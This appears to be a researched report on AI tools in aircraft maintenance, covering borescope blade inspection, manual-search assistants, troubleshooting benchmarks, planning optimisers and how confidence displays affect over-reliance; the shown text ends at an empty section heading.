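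Aust and Pons describe a 1983 study in which Colin Drury and M. Sinclair compared human inspectors with a machine that examined small steel cylinders. The machine detected most faults but was inconsistent about which ones to reject, and the inspectors did better overall. An obvious solution would be to have the machine look for faults and an inspector decide which ones to reject.

*Evaluation of best system performance* (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003) compared people working alone, a computer that searched while a person decided, and a system in which both searched and both decided. The shared system performed best. This is evidence against handing the whole search to the software, although the computers were much weaker than today's and the experiment had no condition in which the person searched first. The same group had built a simulator for such studies, described in *A visual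 inspection simulator for hybrid environments* (Jiang, Bingham and colleagues, 2002). The simulator used printed circuit boards, which are flatter and more uniform than the inside of an engine.

Radiology can supply a better test design, though findings from chest X-rays may not apply to turbine blades. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data on 324 patients to compare the AI's assessments, radiologists' assessments from the X-ray alone, and radiologists' assessments after also seeing the AI's. It applies a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part, so the radiologist's contribution has to justify the time. An engine shop could run the same comparison on blades with known damage, and add a condition in which inspectors record their own assessment before seeing the AI's.

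For now, whether a person or the AI looks at the pictures first has to depend on the job. Having the person look first makes sense when there are few pictures and a missed crack could destroy an engine. Having the AI look first is easier to defend for thousands of pictures of common, well-understood damage, provided that people still search some of the pictures the AI left unmarked in full.

### What GE Aerospace reports

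GE Aerospace (2025) began deploying its AI-enabled Blade Inspection Tool for narrowbody engines in February 2025. Trained technicians photograph the turbine blades, and the AI guides their choice of which pictures to review. This is close to the AI-first order, but it adds the risk that technicians miss damage in pictures nobody opens. When the AI only marks areas within a picture, a technician can at least glance at the unmarked part on the screen.

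The tool is well beyond the trial stage. Aviation Space India reports that it had by then been used for about three years on the GEnx, an engine for widebody aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace deploys AI-enabled inspection tool for commercial aircraft* (2025) says that more than a dozen GE repair shops and customers that service the LEAP, an engine for narrowbody aircraft, were receiving it.

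GE's clearest claim, on its AI page for 2026, is that on-wing blade inspection is 50% faster than with the past approach. The time saved matters to an airline with an aircraft on the ground, but the figure does not measure how much damage the inspection finds.

The company is less definite about damage found, and makes only predictions. GE Aerospace (2024) said that it "expected" the tools for the LEAP and the larger GE9X to increase accuracy. The company also says that users of a separate AI-assisted borescope, developed with Waygate Technologies, "should see" a higher probability of detection and less mental fatigue.

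*We've improved detection rates by 45%* (Chowdhary, 2025), an interview with a GE vice-president, makes a stronger claim in its headline, but the headline doesn't give the earlier rate. Since detection can't exceed 100%, that rate was at most about 69% if the improvement is relative, or 55% if it is in percentage points. Either is plausible given how people performed on borescope pictures in the blade study, but a buyer would need to know which one GE means and what happened to false alarms.

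Aviation Week's *GE Accelerates Aftermarket Technology* reports that GE sees automated image analysis as a way to isolate problems that need an expert's review. GE does not present these tools as replacements for inspectors. It has also built a tool that lets an inspector and a remote expert examine the same images together.

An airline could also test how much damage the AI misses by having technicians review a random sample of the pictures it did not select. If they review 300 pictures and find no damage, the airline can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected pictures show damage. This result is less informative when damage is rare. If only 1% of all pictures showed damage to begin with, it would not prove that the AI had found any of it. Adding pictures of known damage to the set would give an answer much sooner, and show whether technicians still recognise damage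 when the AI has not pointed it out.

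## Manual search and troubleshooting assistants

A technician who gets an alert about a valve or finds a dent in a blade still needs the right procedure from the manual. Assistants built on language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and write answers in ordinary language, can find a page in seconds. There is much less evidence that technicians using them get the complete procedure for the aircraft they are working on.

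### How long technicians spend looking

Companies that sell search software often say that technicians spend up to 40% of their time looking things up. Flatirons Solutions' *The MRO Challenge to Achieve Optimal Maintenance Performance* credits the figure to "studies" but names none. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 40% and credits Hobbs. But Hobbs's 2008 review for the ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, gives 25 to 40% for time spent "dealing with" documentation, which would include reading procedures and signing for work. Hobbs attributes the figure to the FAA without citing a study.

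Ha and colleagues also cite *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), an FAA report on a workshop of 28 specialists, who did not time technicians at work. The origin of the figure is therefore unclear, and the wording has changed from "dealing with" to "searching".

Hobbs (2004) collected 666 observations by asking 25 technicians at two international airlines to describe their current task every 15 minutes. Preparation took more time than any other stage of a job, and technicians also had to solve problems during it. They spent 15 to 20% of their time on work packages they had never done before. Paeez describes a study in which airline technicians spent more time on documentation when the task was less familiar. An assistant will probably save the most time on unfamiliar jobs, where a technician is also least likely to notice a wrong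 answer.

Searching is slow partly because the instructions for one task can be in dozens of places. At the FAA workshop, the president of a repair company described an Airbus A320 that left the runway because of a cross-wired connector in its anti-skid braking system. Work on that connector required 62 manual references, 11 service bulletins and an airworthiness directive, which together weighed 6.25 pounds when printed.

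### Why some start without the manual

Technicians skip the manual not only because searching it is slow but also because some procedures are awkward, which a faster search will not fix. In a European study that the ATSB review cites, 34% of technicians said they had departed from the formal procedure on their most recent task, most commonly because they had an easier or quicker way or because the procedure was unclear. In a US survey, technicians rarely found errors in manuals, but only 18% agreed that the manual describes the easiest way to do a procedure.

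An assistant also can't help people who think they already know the answer. In 1990 a British Airways shift manager fitted a windscreen without thoroughly checking the manual or looking in the parts catalogue. The manager chose the bolts by matching them to an old one. Most were about 0.026 inches too narrow, and the windscreen blew out as the aircraft climbed, partly ejecting the pilot. An assistant could have named the right bolt in seconds, but the manager had already ignored a stores supervisor who tried to do the same.

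Colin Drury, the inspection researcher, told the FAA workshop that technicians can collect the wrong document, or collect the right one but fail to read it, understand it or carry out its steps. A search assistant mainly helps people find the right document. It might also help them understand a step by explaining it, but a short summary makes it easier to skip the original. Drury had also analysed errors on a hurriedly written task card and found none where the card met human factors guidelines, so airlines that buy a search tool still have good reason to fix their documents.

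### How an assistant finds a page and writes an answer

Many of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages in the manual and a language model writes an answer from them. The airline first runs its manuals through a model that converts each passage or page into numbers, so that text with similar meanings gets similar numbers. When a technician asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. The language model then uses the question and the highest-ranked passages to write an answer.

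Ha and colleagues built such an assistant for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. Technicians rely on diagrams and tables as well as text, so the software treats each page as a picture and divides it into patches. It compares every word of the question with every patch, keeps the best match for each word, and adds these up:

page score = sum, over the words of the question, of (highest similarity between that word and any patch on the page)

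The five pages with the highest scores go to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which writes the answer.

Errors can enter at every step.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the technician sees |
|---|---|---|
| The airline loads its manuals | An old revision stays in the system | An accurate quotation from a page that is no longer valid |
| The software selects an aircraft's documents | It includes those of another variant | The right task with the wrong part number or limit |
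| The software ranks the pages | The right page does not rank high enough | An answer based on a related page |
| The language model writes the answer | It omits a warning or invents a step | A fluent procedure that differs from the manual |

An outdated page, or a page for another variant, is particularly hard to spot because it is a genuine page from a genuine manual.

Similarity is a weak guide to the right page when two pages differ by a single number. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) evaluated retrieval models on *CAMB*, a set of tests for civil aviation maintenance, and found that the models favoured passages with a similar meaning but were less accurate at finding the right facts. One test mixed each correct pairing of a fault and its description with three wrong pairings that looked similar.

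CAMB also includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them covering 12 aircraft types. Language models available in 2025 answered 60 to 70% correctly. Step-by-step reasoning was not significantly more accurate than answering immediately, because the models lacked knowledge and confused concepts. Current models would probably do better. But manufacturers can change a limit after a model is trained, so even an assistant that recalls limits correctly needs the current manual.

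### What the Cessna 172 study tested

Ha and colleagues tested their assistant with 400 questions about a 961-page manual. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the questions from the manual. Two maintenance researchers and two technicians who had worked on the Cessna 172 checked the questions and answers.

| Type of question | Right page ranked first | Right page in the first five |
|---|---|---|
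| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |
| All questions | 68.95% | 93.37% |

Finding five pages took 11.93 seconds on an ordinary processor, and writing the answer took another 4.95 seconds, for a total of about 17 seconds. Each question cost less than one cent.

A 93.37% success rate means the software misses the right page for about one question in 15. If misses are independent, a technician who asks ten such questions has roughly an even chance of at least one miss.

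In one retrieval failure, the software searched for how to remove a radio antenna and found page 338, which has a diagram, but not page 337, which has the procedure. GPT-4.1 then wrote five plausible steps based on the diagrams it had. It omitted the manual's first instruction, to set the master switch to OFF. It also listed disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, but in the manual's procedure the technician removes the screws first, then pulls the antenna away to disconnect the cable.

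In another case, the software failed to find a caution about installing an avionics unit. The procedure starts on page 333, but the caution comes on page 336, after two figures. The search scores each page separately, so it did not link the two pages as parts of one procedure. A technician who asked only how to install the unit might never see the caution.

The study also scored 100 of the written answers on how closely their meaning matched a reference answer, and the average was 87.2%. This is not the share of correct answers, since an answer with one wrong digit could score almost as well as a correct one. The assistant gave the correct tightening range for one pipe fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, but scored only 86.6%, probably because its answer was much longer than the reference.

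No technicians used the assistant at work, and the study did not compare its speed with searching a PDF or a paper manual. The test was also easier than real use in some ways. The questions came from the manual, so they may match its vocabulary better than a technician's questions would. Ha and colleagues note that one manufacturer's "washer" can be another's "spacer". The software searched only one manual, so it could not choose the wrong aircraft type. Every question had an answer, so it never had to report that the manual did not contain one.

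Commercial products cover far more pages. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* describes webAI's assistant, which covers about 34,000 pages for a fleet of regional jets. The headline figure, a 98% time saving, comes from webAI. A buyer should also ask whether the technicians found every page they needed, since a search may be quick because it stopped too soon.

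### When the fault is not in the procedure

A troubleshooting procedure may not cover an aircraft's fault, as the Dutch technicians found with their highly computerised aircraft. A good assistant would then decline to name a next step. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 1,676 conversations made from 50 troubleshooting flowcharts. The flowcharts came from a consumer manufacturer and covered equipment such as conveyor belts and robots.

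In half of the conversations, the worker reported only what the flowchart covered. In the other half, the worker also reported a symptom or fault outside the flowchart, or asked something unrelated. Ten models received the whole flowchart and an instruction to decline if nothing in it matched.

| What the model did | Lowest of ten models | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| **When the flowchart covered the report** | | |
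| Named the correct next step | 70.1% | 85.0% |
| **When the flowchart did not cover it** | | |
| Correctly declined to name a step | 27.4% | 81.3% |
| Named a real step that did not apply | 15.7% | 67.4% |
| Invented a step | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Models given the flowchart seldom invented steps, but they often chose a real step that did not fit the situation. Software that checks whether a step exists in the manual would accept such an answer. A technician who opened the source page might accept it too, because the step would be there.

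If 50 in every 1,000 questions had no answer in the procedure, the best of these models would still give a wrong answer to about nine of them, and the worst to about 36. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may decline more often, but newer models are not always more cautious. Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to answer 81.3% of the time, while the newer Llama 4 Scout did so 39.4% of the time.

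The models also differed in how often they recognised the end of a procedure, from 38.8% to 98.5% of the time. In aircraft maintenance, a model that continues past the last step could lead a technician to remove a part unnecessarily.

### What people do with a list on a screen

A checklist can change how people inspect an aircraft even when it is correct. *Preliminary investigation of wearable computers for task guidance in aircraft inspection* (Ockerman and Pritchett, 1998) compared pilots' usual preflight inspection of a light aircraft with inspections guided by two versions of a voice-activated wearable computer. A third of the pilots inspected from memory, as many private pilots do. The others used the computer, which presented the manufacturer's checklist. The checklist was not very detailed and omitted some items that a pilot should examine.

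*A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance* (Ockerman and Pritchett, 2000) reports that pilots with the computer made few if any checks beyond the list. Nine of the ten who used it said they had inspected the aircraft differently from normal, and one commented that following the computer took less effort than recalling the usual routine. With so few pilots, the experiment produced few statistically significant differences. The results are still concerning, because these pilots knew how to inspect an aircraft and apparently stopped using some of that knowledge.

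Following a list closely can also improve the work. The same review describes a field study in which people inspecting military jets did better with repair information on a wearable computer than on paper, because they kept more closely to the directions, which were thorough and suited the situation. Unlike instructions for assembling a part, which can list every action in advance, an inspection checklist can cover only the most likely or most important faults. If an inspector asks an assistant what to check and gets six items, the screen should show whether they are the whole task or a minimum.

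The pilots may have behaved this way because a small screen shows each step on its own. In an origami experiment that Ockerman and Pritchett describe, people who used a book finished significantly faster than people who used a head-mounted display, with no significant difference in accuracy. The book had all the instructions on one page, so its users could look ahead and see what a fold was for.

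A later experiment, *Improving performance on procedural tasks through presentation of locational procedure context* (2004), tested a remedy on the same kind of pre-flight inspection. The wearable computer showed where each step belonged in the whole procedure, which improved the inspection on one measure but not another. The experiment also found some evidence that the medium made no difference to performance. Showing a step's place in the procedure is therefore worth doing, but is unlikely by itself to stop over-reliance.

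### What the assistant should show

The assistant should open the source page beside the answer. In the antenna case, the technician would have seen a diagram with no removal steps, a clear sign that the steps in the answer came from somewhere else. The pages before and after should be one swipe away, since the correct procedure in that case was on the previous page.

An airline could go further and show no generated text, as in webAI's "citations-only" mode, which displays only the source pages. This rules out invented steps, but the technician loses the model's help with tasks whose instructions are spread across dozens of places. A reasonable compromise would be to use the language model to explain which documents apply and why, but copy every step, limit and part number word for word from the manual.

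Displaying the source does not help if the page is for another aircraft. At a repair shop, the instructions can differ between two aircraft of the same type because they depend on the owner and registration. Even a technician who did the same job last week can't assume nothing has changed. AviationPros' *A Pound of Airplane Equals a Pound of Paper* warns that the current aircraft may have a different configuration, or software that makes it behave differently during a test. The assistant should therefore ask for the registration first, search only the documents for that aircraft, and keep the registration and revision date on the screen. Each time the manufacturer revises the manual, someone has to process the new pages before the assistant can find them.

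The software should treat warnings differently from other text because technicians may not know to ask about them. When a search finds any page of a procedure, the software should open the whole procedure, with every warning and caution in its original words and position. Manuals number their tasks by system and subsystem, so the software could use those numbers to find where a task starts and ends. Showing the whole procedure would also guard against the Air Midwest error, in which the technician and the inspector did only the steps that seemed relevant.

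Designers have to build in a visible "not found" message, because a similarity search always has highest-scoring pages, even if none of them answers the question. The airline can set a minimum score, but a high minimum hides some correct pages and a low one lets irrelevant pages through. The message should also suggest a next step, such as contacting the engineering department, and could list the nearest pages under a heading warning that they may not apply.

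To notice that a step from the manual does not fit the fault, the technician needs to see when the step applies. Ockerman and Pritchett recommend showing each step's purpose, the conditions under which it is valid, the steps before and after it, and whether it can be undone. For example, adding "if pressure stays low with the pump running" to "replace the valve" gives the technician a condition to check.

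### Gloves, darkness and no signal

A screen that works well in an office may be unusable on an aircraft. Before an Eastern Airlines jet had an accident, a technician replaced oil plugs on two of its engines in the early hours by the headlights of a tug. The plugs were about 12 centimetres inside the engine's service door, and the technician fitted them by feel. They had no O-ring seals, but the technician assumed they did because they had always come with seals fitted. A technician in that position cannot easily scroll through a manual, so the assistant should present the few details that matter, such as "fit a new seal", before the technician reaches into the engine.

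Technicians may be wearing gloves, have greasy hands, or be lying under an engine. Large buttons help with gloves, and high contrast and adjustable brightness help at night. Voice control leaves both hands free, but airports are noisy. The error rate for spoken communication between people in industrial settings is around 3%, according to the ATSB review. If the assistant takes spoken questions, it should display the aircraft registration and task it has recognized and wait for the technician to confirm them. Small devices fit into tight spaces but show less of the procedure, so a technician should be able to read the whole task on a larger screen first.

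The assistant also has to work where there is no signal. Ha and colleagues note that a web version of their system would need a reliable network. The webAI product avoids this by keeping the model and the manuals on an iPad. But a tablet that is offline can miss a revision to the manuals. Each copy of a manual could carry an expiry date, after which the assistant would stop answering until the tablet had reconnected and checked for a newer version.

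## AI recommendations for maintenance planners

Before a technician opens the manual, a planner has decided which aircraft is in the hangar, what work it will get and who will do it. Some airlines now have software that drafts these decisions. Planners can see whether a draft looks tidy much more easily than they can see that it relies on an out-of-date roster or a mistyped due date.

### What a planner has to fit together

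Each routine task has a limit in flight hours, calendar days or flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). Doing a task late is illegal, and doing it early wastes part of the interval. The aircraft must also spend the night at an airport with a free hangar bay, the right parts, and a technician licensed for the work.

Planners can get around some shortages by taking parts from another aircraft. Ansett, then a large Australian airline, often did this, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation into Ansett Australia maintenance safety deficiencies* (2002). It takes at least twice the maintenance time, because technicians have to remove and install parts on two aircraft. A 1997 Boeing review found that Ansett's technicians lacked the time to troubleshoot properly before departure, so 47% of the parts they replaced this way had no defect.

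Planners can also free a slot by deferring a fault when the minimum equipment list allows it. Ansett did this repeatedly in busy periods, and the extra work of flying with persistent faults made its maintenance less efficient. A planner might therefore bring in an aircraft with four deferred faults before any deadline requires it.

### How software builds a schedule

An optimiser is a program that searches for the cheapest plan that obeys a set of rules. A simple one might add up:

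cost of a plan = labour + parts + lost flying + expected cost of failures

The rules could require every task to be done before its due date, each bay to hold only one aircraft at a time, and each job to have its parts and a licensed technician. The program rejects any plan that breaks a rule, however cheap the plan is. Ten aircraft can fill ten hangar slots in more than 3.6 million different orders, so a planner cannot compare them all by hand.

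Software can also group jobs. In Aircraft IT (2026), Stefan Guigas of Lufthansa and Nathan Niebergall, who sells the maintenance software AMOS, describe how the airline's planning tool, AVIATAR, does this. For example, if two filters each require an engine run after replacement, replacing them together saves a run.

Airbus' *SmartPlanif software* describes a similar product that takes account of staff, tools, spare parts, the flying schedule and cost. But a fact can affect the plan only if it appears in the costs or the rules.

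### Two aircraft and one hangar slot

Suppose an airline has one hangar slot on Tuesday night and another on Thursday night. Aircraft A needs an inspection before it can fly on Friday. Aircraft B has a valve with a 30% chance of failing before Thursday night, and a failure would cost $90,000. Each job takes a whole slot.

If B waits until Thursday, the expected cost of a failure is 30% of $90,000, or $27,000. If A waits, the airline pays only $2,000 to reroute A to the base that day. The software therefore recommends maintenance for B on Tuesday and A on Thursday.

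However, only one technician is licensed to do A's inspection. That technician has arranged to be away on Thursday, and nobody has updated the roster. A would then miss its Friday flights, which would cost $60,000.

| Plan | Cost according to the software | Cost if the technician is away |
|---|---|---|
| B on Tuesday, A on Thursday | $2,000 | $62,000 |
| A on Tuesday, B on Thursday | $27,000 | $27,000 |

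If the planner has only heard a rumour of the absence, the recommended plan is still cheaper on average unless the absence is more than about 42% likely (25,000 ÷ 60,000). A phone call would establish whether the rumour is true, but the planner first has to know that the plan depends on this one person.

### How early suggestions affected pilots' plans

Experiments on flight planning suggest that experts may not look for the weak point in a computer's plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to decide what an aircraft should do about bad weather on each of four flights. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of a planning program:

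- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both functions and also displayed a suggested route at the start.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge. A western route was safer. Pilots with the on-request version got the eastern route if they asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the western one if they allowed a little of each.

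| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots with the automatic version compared more directions than anyone else, so they were not accepting the suggestion blindly. Several worked out a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms around it might develop. One said afterwards he preferred the western route.

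The first flight hints at the cause, although every route pilots chose on it was reasonable. The ten pilots who drew their own route had to zoom in where it turned close to a storm. Six of them then chose a wider path, and some talked about what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its suggestion. They generally checked it on the national map and did not look closely at the turn.

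Suggestions also prevented mistakes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes, 19 went north. On the third flight, one pilot with the sketching version chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

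Layton and colleagues' conclusion that a design was able to "induce" 40% of pilots to select a poor plan is too strong. One pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, and with groups this small, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance. The evidence that suggestions draw people towards the computer's route is firmer, since the difference on the first flight was statistically significant, but how often this leads to a bad plan is much less certain.

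In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) call the weakness behind the eastern route "brittleness". It arises when designers cannot anticipate every situation. The usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop", but the third flight shows that this can fail even when the person is an expert who is actively comparing options.

A maintenance planner who treats a roster as certain makes the same kind of error as a pilot who treats a forecast as certain. Planners may be worse placed than the pilots, who could see the weather on the screen, because the software had no record of the technician's absence. On the other hand, planners use the same tool every day, often have more time, and have colleagues who will complain about an impossible plan. Planners are probably also drawn to the first plan on the screen, but the percentages found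 for pilots do not apply to them.

### What airlines use now

Aer Lingus began working with the planning platform AISmartPlan in 2025 and signed a multi-year agreement after a trial, according to Future Travel Experience's *IAG strengthens operational innovation with AISmartPlan deployment at Aer Lingus* (2026). The platform uses flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing limits to match technicians to aircraft, and planners can drag and drop jobs to change the assignments. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* adds that the platform has an AI assistant for questions and reports, and a chat feature that connects planners with technicians. The chat feature could be important because technicians could use it to tell planners about scheduling problems.

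The airline's planning manager, Lucas De Almeida Ramos Faria, says that work that took hours each day now takes minutes, "with far greater confidence in the outcome". The time saved is valuable because slow manual planning had limited how far ahead the airline could plan. But confidence does not measure the quality of a plan, and neither account reports how often planners change the software's proposals or whether fewer jobs run late. AISmartPlan's founder, Nicolas Grondin, says the goal has always been to "fully automate maintenance planning". An airline that did this would need some other way to catch facts missing from the data.

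Lufthansa had 173 aircraft in a "soft" launch of AVIATAR's automated planning in early 2026. AVIATAR can create work packages, the sets of jobs for one maintenance visit, without any clicks, but planners are still responsible for them. Lufthansa tells its staff that the software does not plan better than a person, and it held roadshows at every station in Germany to ease fears about being replaced. Guigas says that the accuracy and reliability of planning data still need a lot of work. This admission is more informative than the praise in the account, because it comes from people who run or sell the software. They give no results on how planners respond to a bad proposal.

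### When an inspection is missing from the data

In June 1997 Boeing introduced a programme of inspections for metal fatigue on the 767. Ansett's staff did not notice for almost two and a half years that some were due by 25,000 cycles, which several of the airline's aircraft had already passed when the programme began. They also failed at first to act on further inspections that Boeing added in June 2000. Ansett withdrew six aircraft from service that December.

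A few months later Ansett discovered that it had not acted on a Boeing bulletin about cracks in a fitting that helps hold the engine to the wing. An engineer had prepared the paperwork, and a team leader had sent it back for more work. The tracking system could not show that the paperwork was back with the engineer or report overdue items. Inspections then found cracks on three aircraft.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau also blamed heavy workloads and poor communication, and argued that a system is deficient if one or two people's mistakes can defeat it. Ansett had been building a replacement that could import the manufacturer's data electronically. While preparing for it, staff found about 20,000 data items with anomalies. Management halted the full project in July 2000, five months before the first aircraft came out of service.

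Like Ansett, Southwest Airlines missed inspections. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Southwest had no adequate system for making sure it completed repeat inspections for fuselage cracks. The airline flew 46 aircraft without those inspections for up to nine months, on more than 60,000 flights in all. It discovered the problem in March 2007 and told an FAA inspector the next day, but the inspector did not direct the airline to ground the aircraft.

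Other cases involve data that someone entered incorrectly or left out. CASA's *Computerised Maintenance Control Management* (2013), a bulletin from Australia's aviation regulator, describes an operator that had to ground a fleet of helicopters because of incorrect data in its tracking software. The operator found the error only while moving to another supplier's software. In the New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority's *I learned about maintenance control*, someone who tracked an aircraft's maintenance on a spreadsheet recalls leaving out a hydraulic pump that was plainly listed in the logbooks. The same person tracked another component only by calendar time, although it also had a flying-hour limit.

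The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Maintenance Tasks Overrun* (2026) counts ten reported cases of overdue maintenance tasks between January 2025 and May 2026, most of them caused by mistakes in manual data entry. Under Malaysian rules, an overdue task invalidates the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

None of these cases involved an AI planner, but an optimiser would be affected by the same data errors. It cannot schedule maintenance for a pump that is missing from the data, and its plan would still appear to meet every deadline. It could also remove a safety margin. If someone enters a 5,000-hour limit as 5,200, a planner who habitually schedules such tasks 300 hours early would schedule this one at 4,900 hours, still within the true limit. Software that uses as much of the interval as possible might schedule it at 5,190, which is 190 hours late.

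CASA recommends linking the software's data to the manufacturer's master document and having a qualified outsider audit the two against each other every year. If an inspection does not apply to an aircraft, it should stay in the data with an explanation, so that later readers know it was not overlooked. The Malaysian authority wants someone to cross-check the interval before the task goes into the schedule. An airline should do this before it installs an optimiser, because planners will have less reason to look up individual limits afterwards.

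### What a planning screen should show

In the two-aircraft example, a useful screen would show that the plan needs one particular technician on Thursday, that nobody else has the required licence, and that the roster is nine days old. The software could test which facts would change the recommendation if they were wrong and put those at the top, since a list of every assumption would be too long to read.

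It should also show substantially different alternatives. Layton and colleagues suggest displaying the best route on each side of a storm, which they expect would make people look at the data to choose between them. For maintenance, the software would show the best plan with A first beside the best plan with B first. They also warn that people may fixate on the alternatives offered and overlook a better one. In the example, neither plan includes a quick test of B's valve at the gate, which might show that the valve is sound. Planners therefore need to be able to enter their own plan and have the software estimate its cost in the same way. Niebergall says a related tool for heavy maintenance, which seven customers are helping to test, can run unlimited scenarios and show their effects within minutes.

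Speed creates a new problem, because software that can replan in minutes can also change the plan every few minutes. Each change may send a part to the wrong airport or leave a technician preparing for a job that has moved. One remedy is to add a charge for disruption:

cost of a new plan = its ordinary cost + (charge per moved job × number of jobs moved)

If the charge for moving a job is $500, a new plan that moves 12 jobs has to save more than $6,000 to replace the published one. The charge should rise as the job's date gets closer, since moving a job scheduled for tonight causes more trouble than moving one scheduled for next month. Airbus says that predicting maintenance needs makes plans more stable. That is plausible if the predictions are steady, but a valve should not keep changing places in the queue because its predicted chance of failure varies between 28% and 32% from day to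 day.

Lufthansa is preparing a feature that lets planners lock a maintenance event to a date and a work package. The software still has to warn them if a corrected due date makes the locked plan illegal.

Lufthansa also asks anyone who changes a work package to change its description, so that colleagues know a person has worked on it. The record would be more useful if it included the reason for the change. The next shift would know not to reverse a change marked "Technician away on Thursday", and several such entries in a month would show that the roster is unreliable. That reason should expire after Thursday, or the software may keep planning around an absence that has ended. Planners must also be able to record the reason quickly, because a planner with a long form and an aircraft waiting will probably pick the first option on the list.

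## What helps people judge a recommendation

Most recommendations from good software are right, so a technician or planner has to pick out the few that are wrong. An airline can try to help them by displaying the software's confidence, explaining its recommendations, changing the order of their work, or training them.

A remedy for over-reliance can also lead people to reject more correct recommendations. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A technician accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, which makes 90 good decisions. After the airline adds a warning to the screen, the technician accepts only 4 of the wrong recommendations, but also only 80 of the right ones, which makes 86 good decisions. The warning halves over-reliance, but it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right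 one.

Few experiments on these remedies have involved technicians. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on AI recommendations uses simple, artificial tasks and people with no expertise in them. Studies of pilots, clinicians and people diagnosing hydraulic systems are closer to maintenance, but they are small.

### Showing how confident the software is

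A confidence score lets a technician act quickly on recommendations with high scores and check those with low scores more carefully. This works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that recommendations scored 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

In this invented example, two programs each make 100 recommendations at each score.

| Score on the screen | Right, calibrated program | Right, overconfident program |
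|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 60% | 60 | 50 |

A technician who checks only the recommendations that score below 90% would let through 5 errors from the calibrated program and 20 from the overconfident one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI helpers, notes that modern neural networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence.

An airline can test calibration by comparing the software's confidence scores with what technicians found, but it needs many cases. If 16 of 20 recommendations scored at 80% turn out right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If 160 of 200 turn out right, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The airline also has to repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

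Software can be perfectly calibrated and still give technicians no way to tell correct alerts from incorrect ones. This happens, for example, if half of all alerts are correct and the software displays 50% for every alert. Calibration on past cases is also a poor guide to cases unlike those the software learned from. Johnson, Alarcon and colleagues distinguish between a model's errors on categories it has learned and its errors on things outside those categories. Errors on an unfamiliar kind of blade damage would belong to the second group, and a high confidence score for such damage would deserve little weight.

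Confidence scores seem to help people judge a recommendation when the scores are reasonably accurate. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw continually updated confidence scores were less likely to follow an aid blindly (cited in Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*). *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. Confidence scores led people to rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while text explanations left their reliance about the same.

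In an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right 81% of the time. Clinicians agreed with it less, by about 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and took longer over the diagnosis when it displayed a confidence score below 90% than when it displayed no score. A designer would want this behaviour, although the study does not show that the extra time made the clinicians more accurate.

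The paper also concludes, on weak evidence, that high scores caused over-reliance and reduced accuracy. The reported fall was only 1.5 percentage points. The results list a much larger fall for low scores as not significant, which suggests a mix-up in the figures. All the clinicians also saw the versions of the tool in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences.

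A score can also change how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with about 200 people, found that participants were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI displayed high certainty. A program that overstates its certainty could therefore make technicians overconfident. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer.

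Reading a confidence score takes a second, and most of the added work comes from the checks that low scores prompt. The score also has to suit the kind of recommendation. McAtee, in *Aerospace · AI Product Design*, describes an aircraft maintenance tool that groups its suggestions by source. It shows a confidence score for suggestions drawn from repair history but not for those prescribed by the manual alone. This is sensible because an instruction in approved data is not a probability. Scores based on repair history still need careful interpretation, because technicians may have replaced some parts that were sound.

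### Explaining the recommendation

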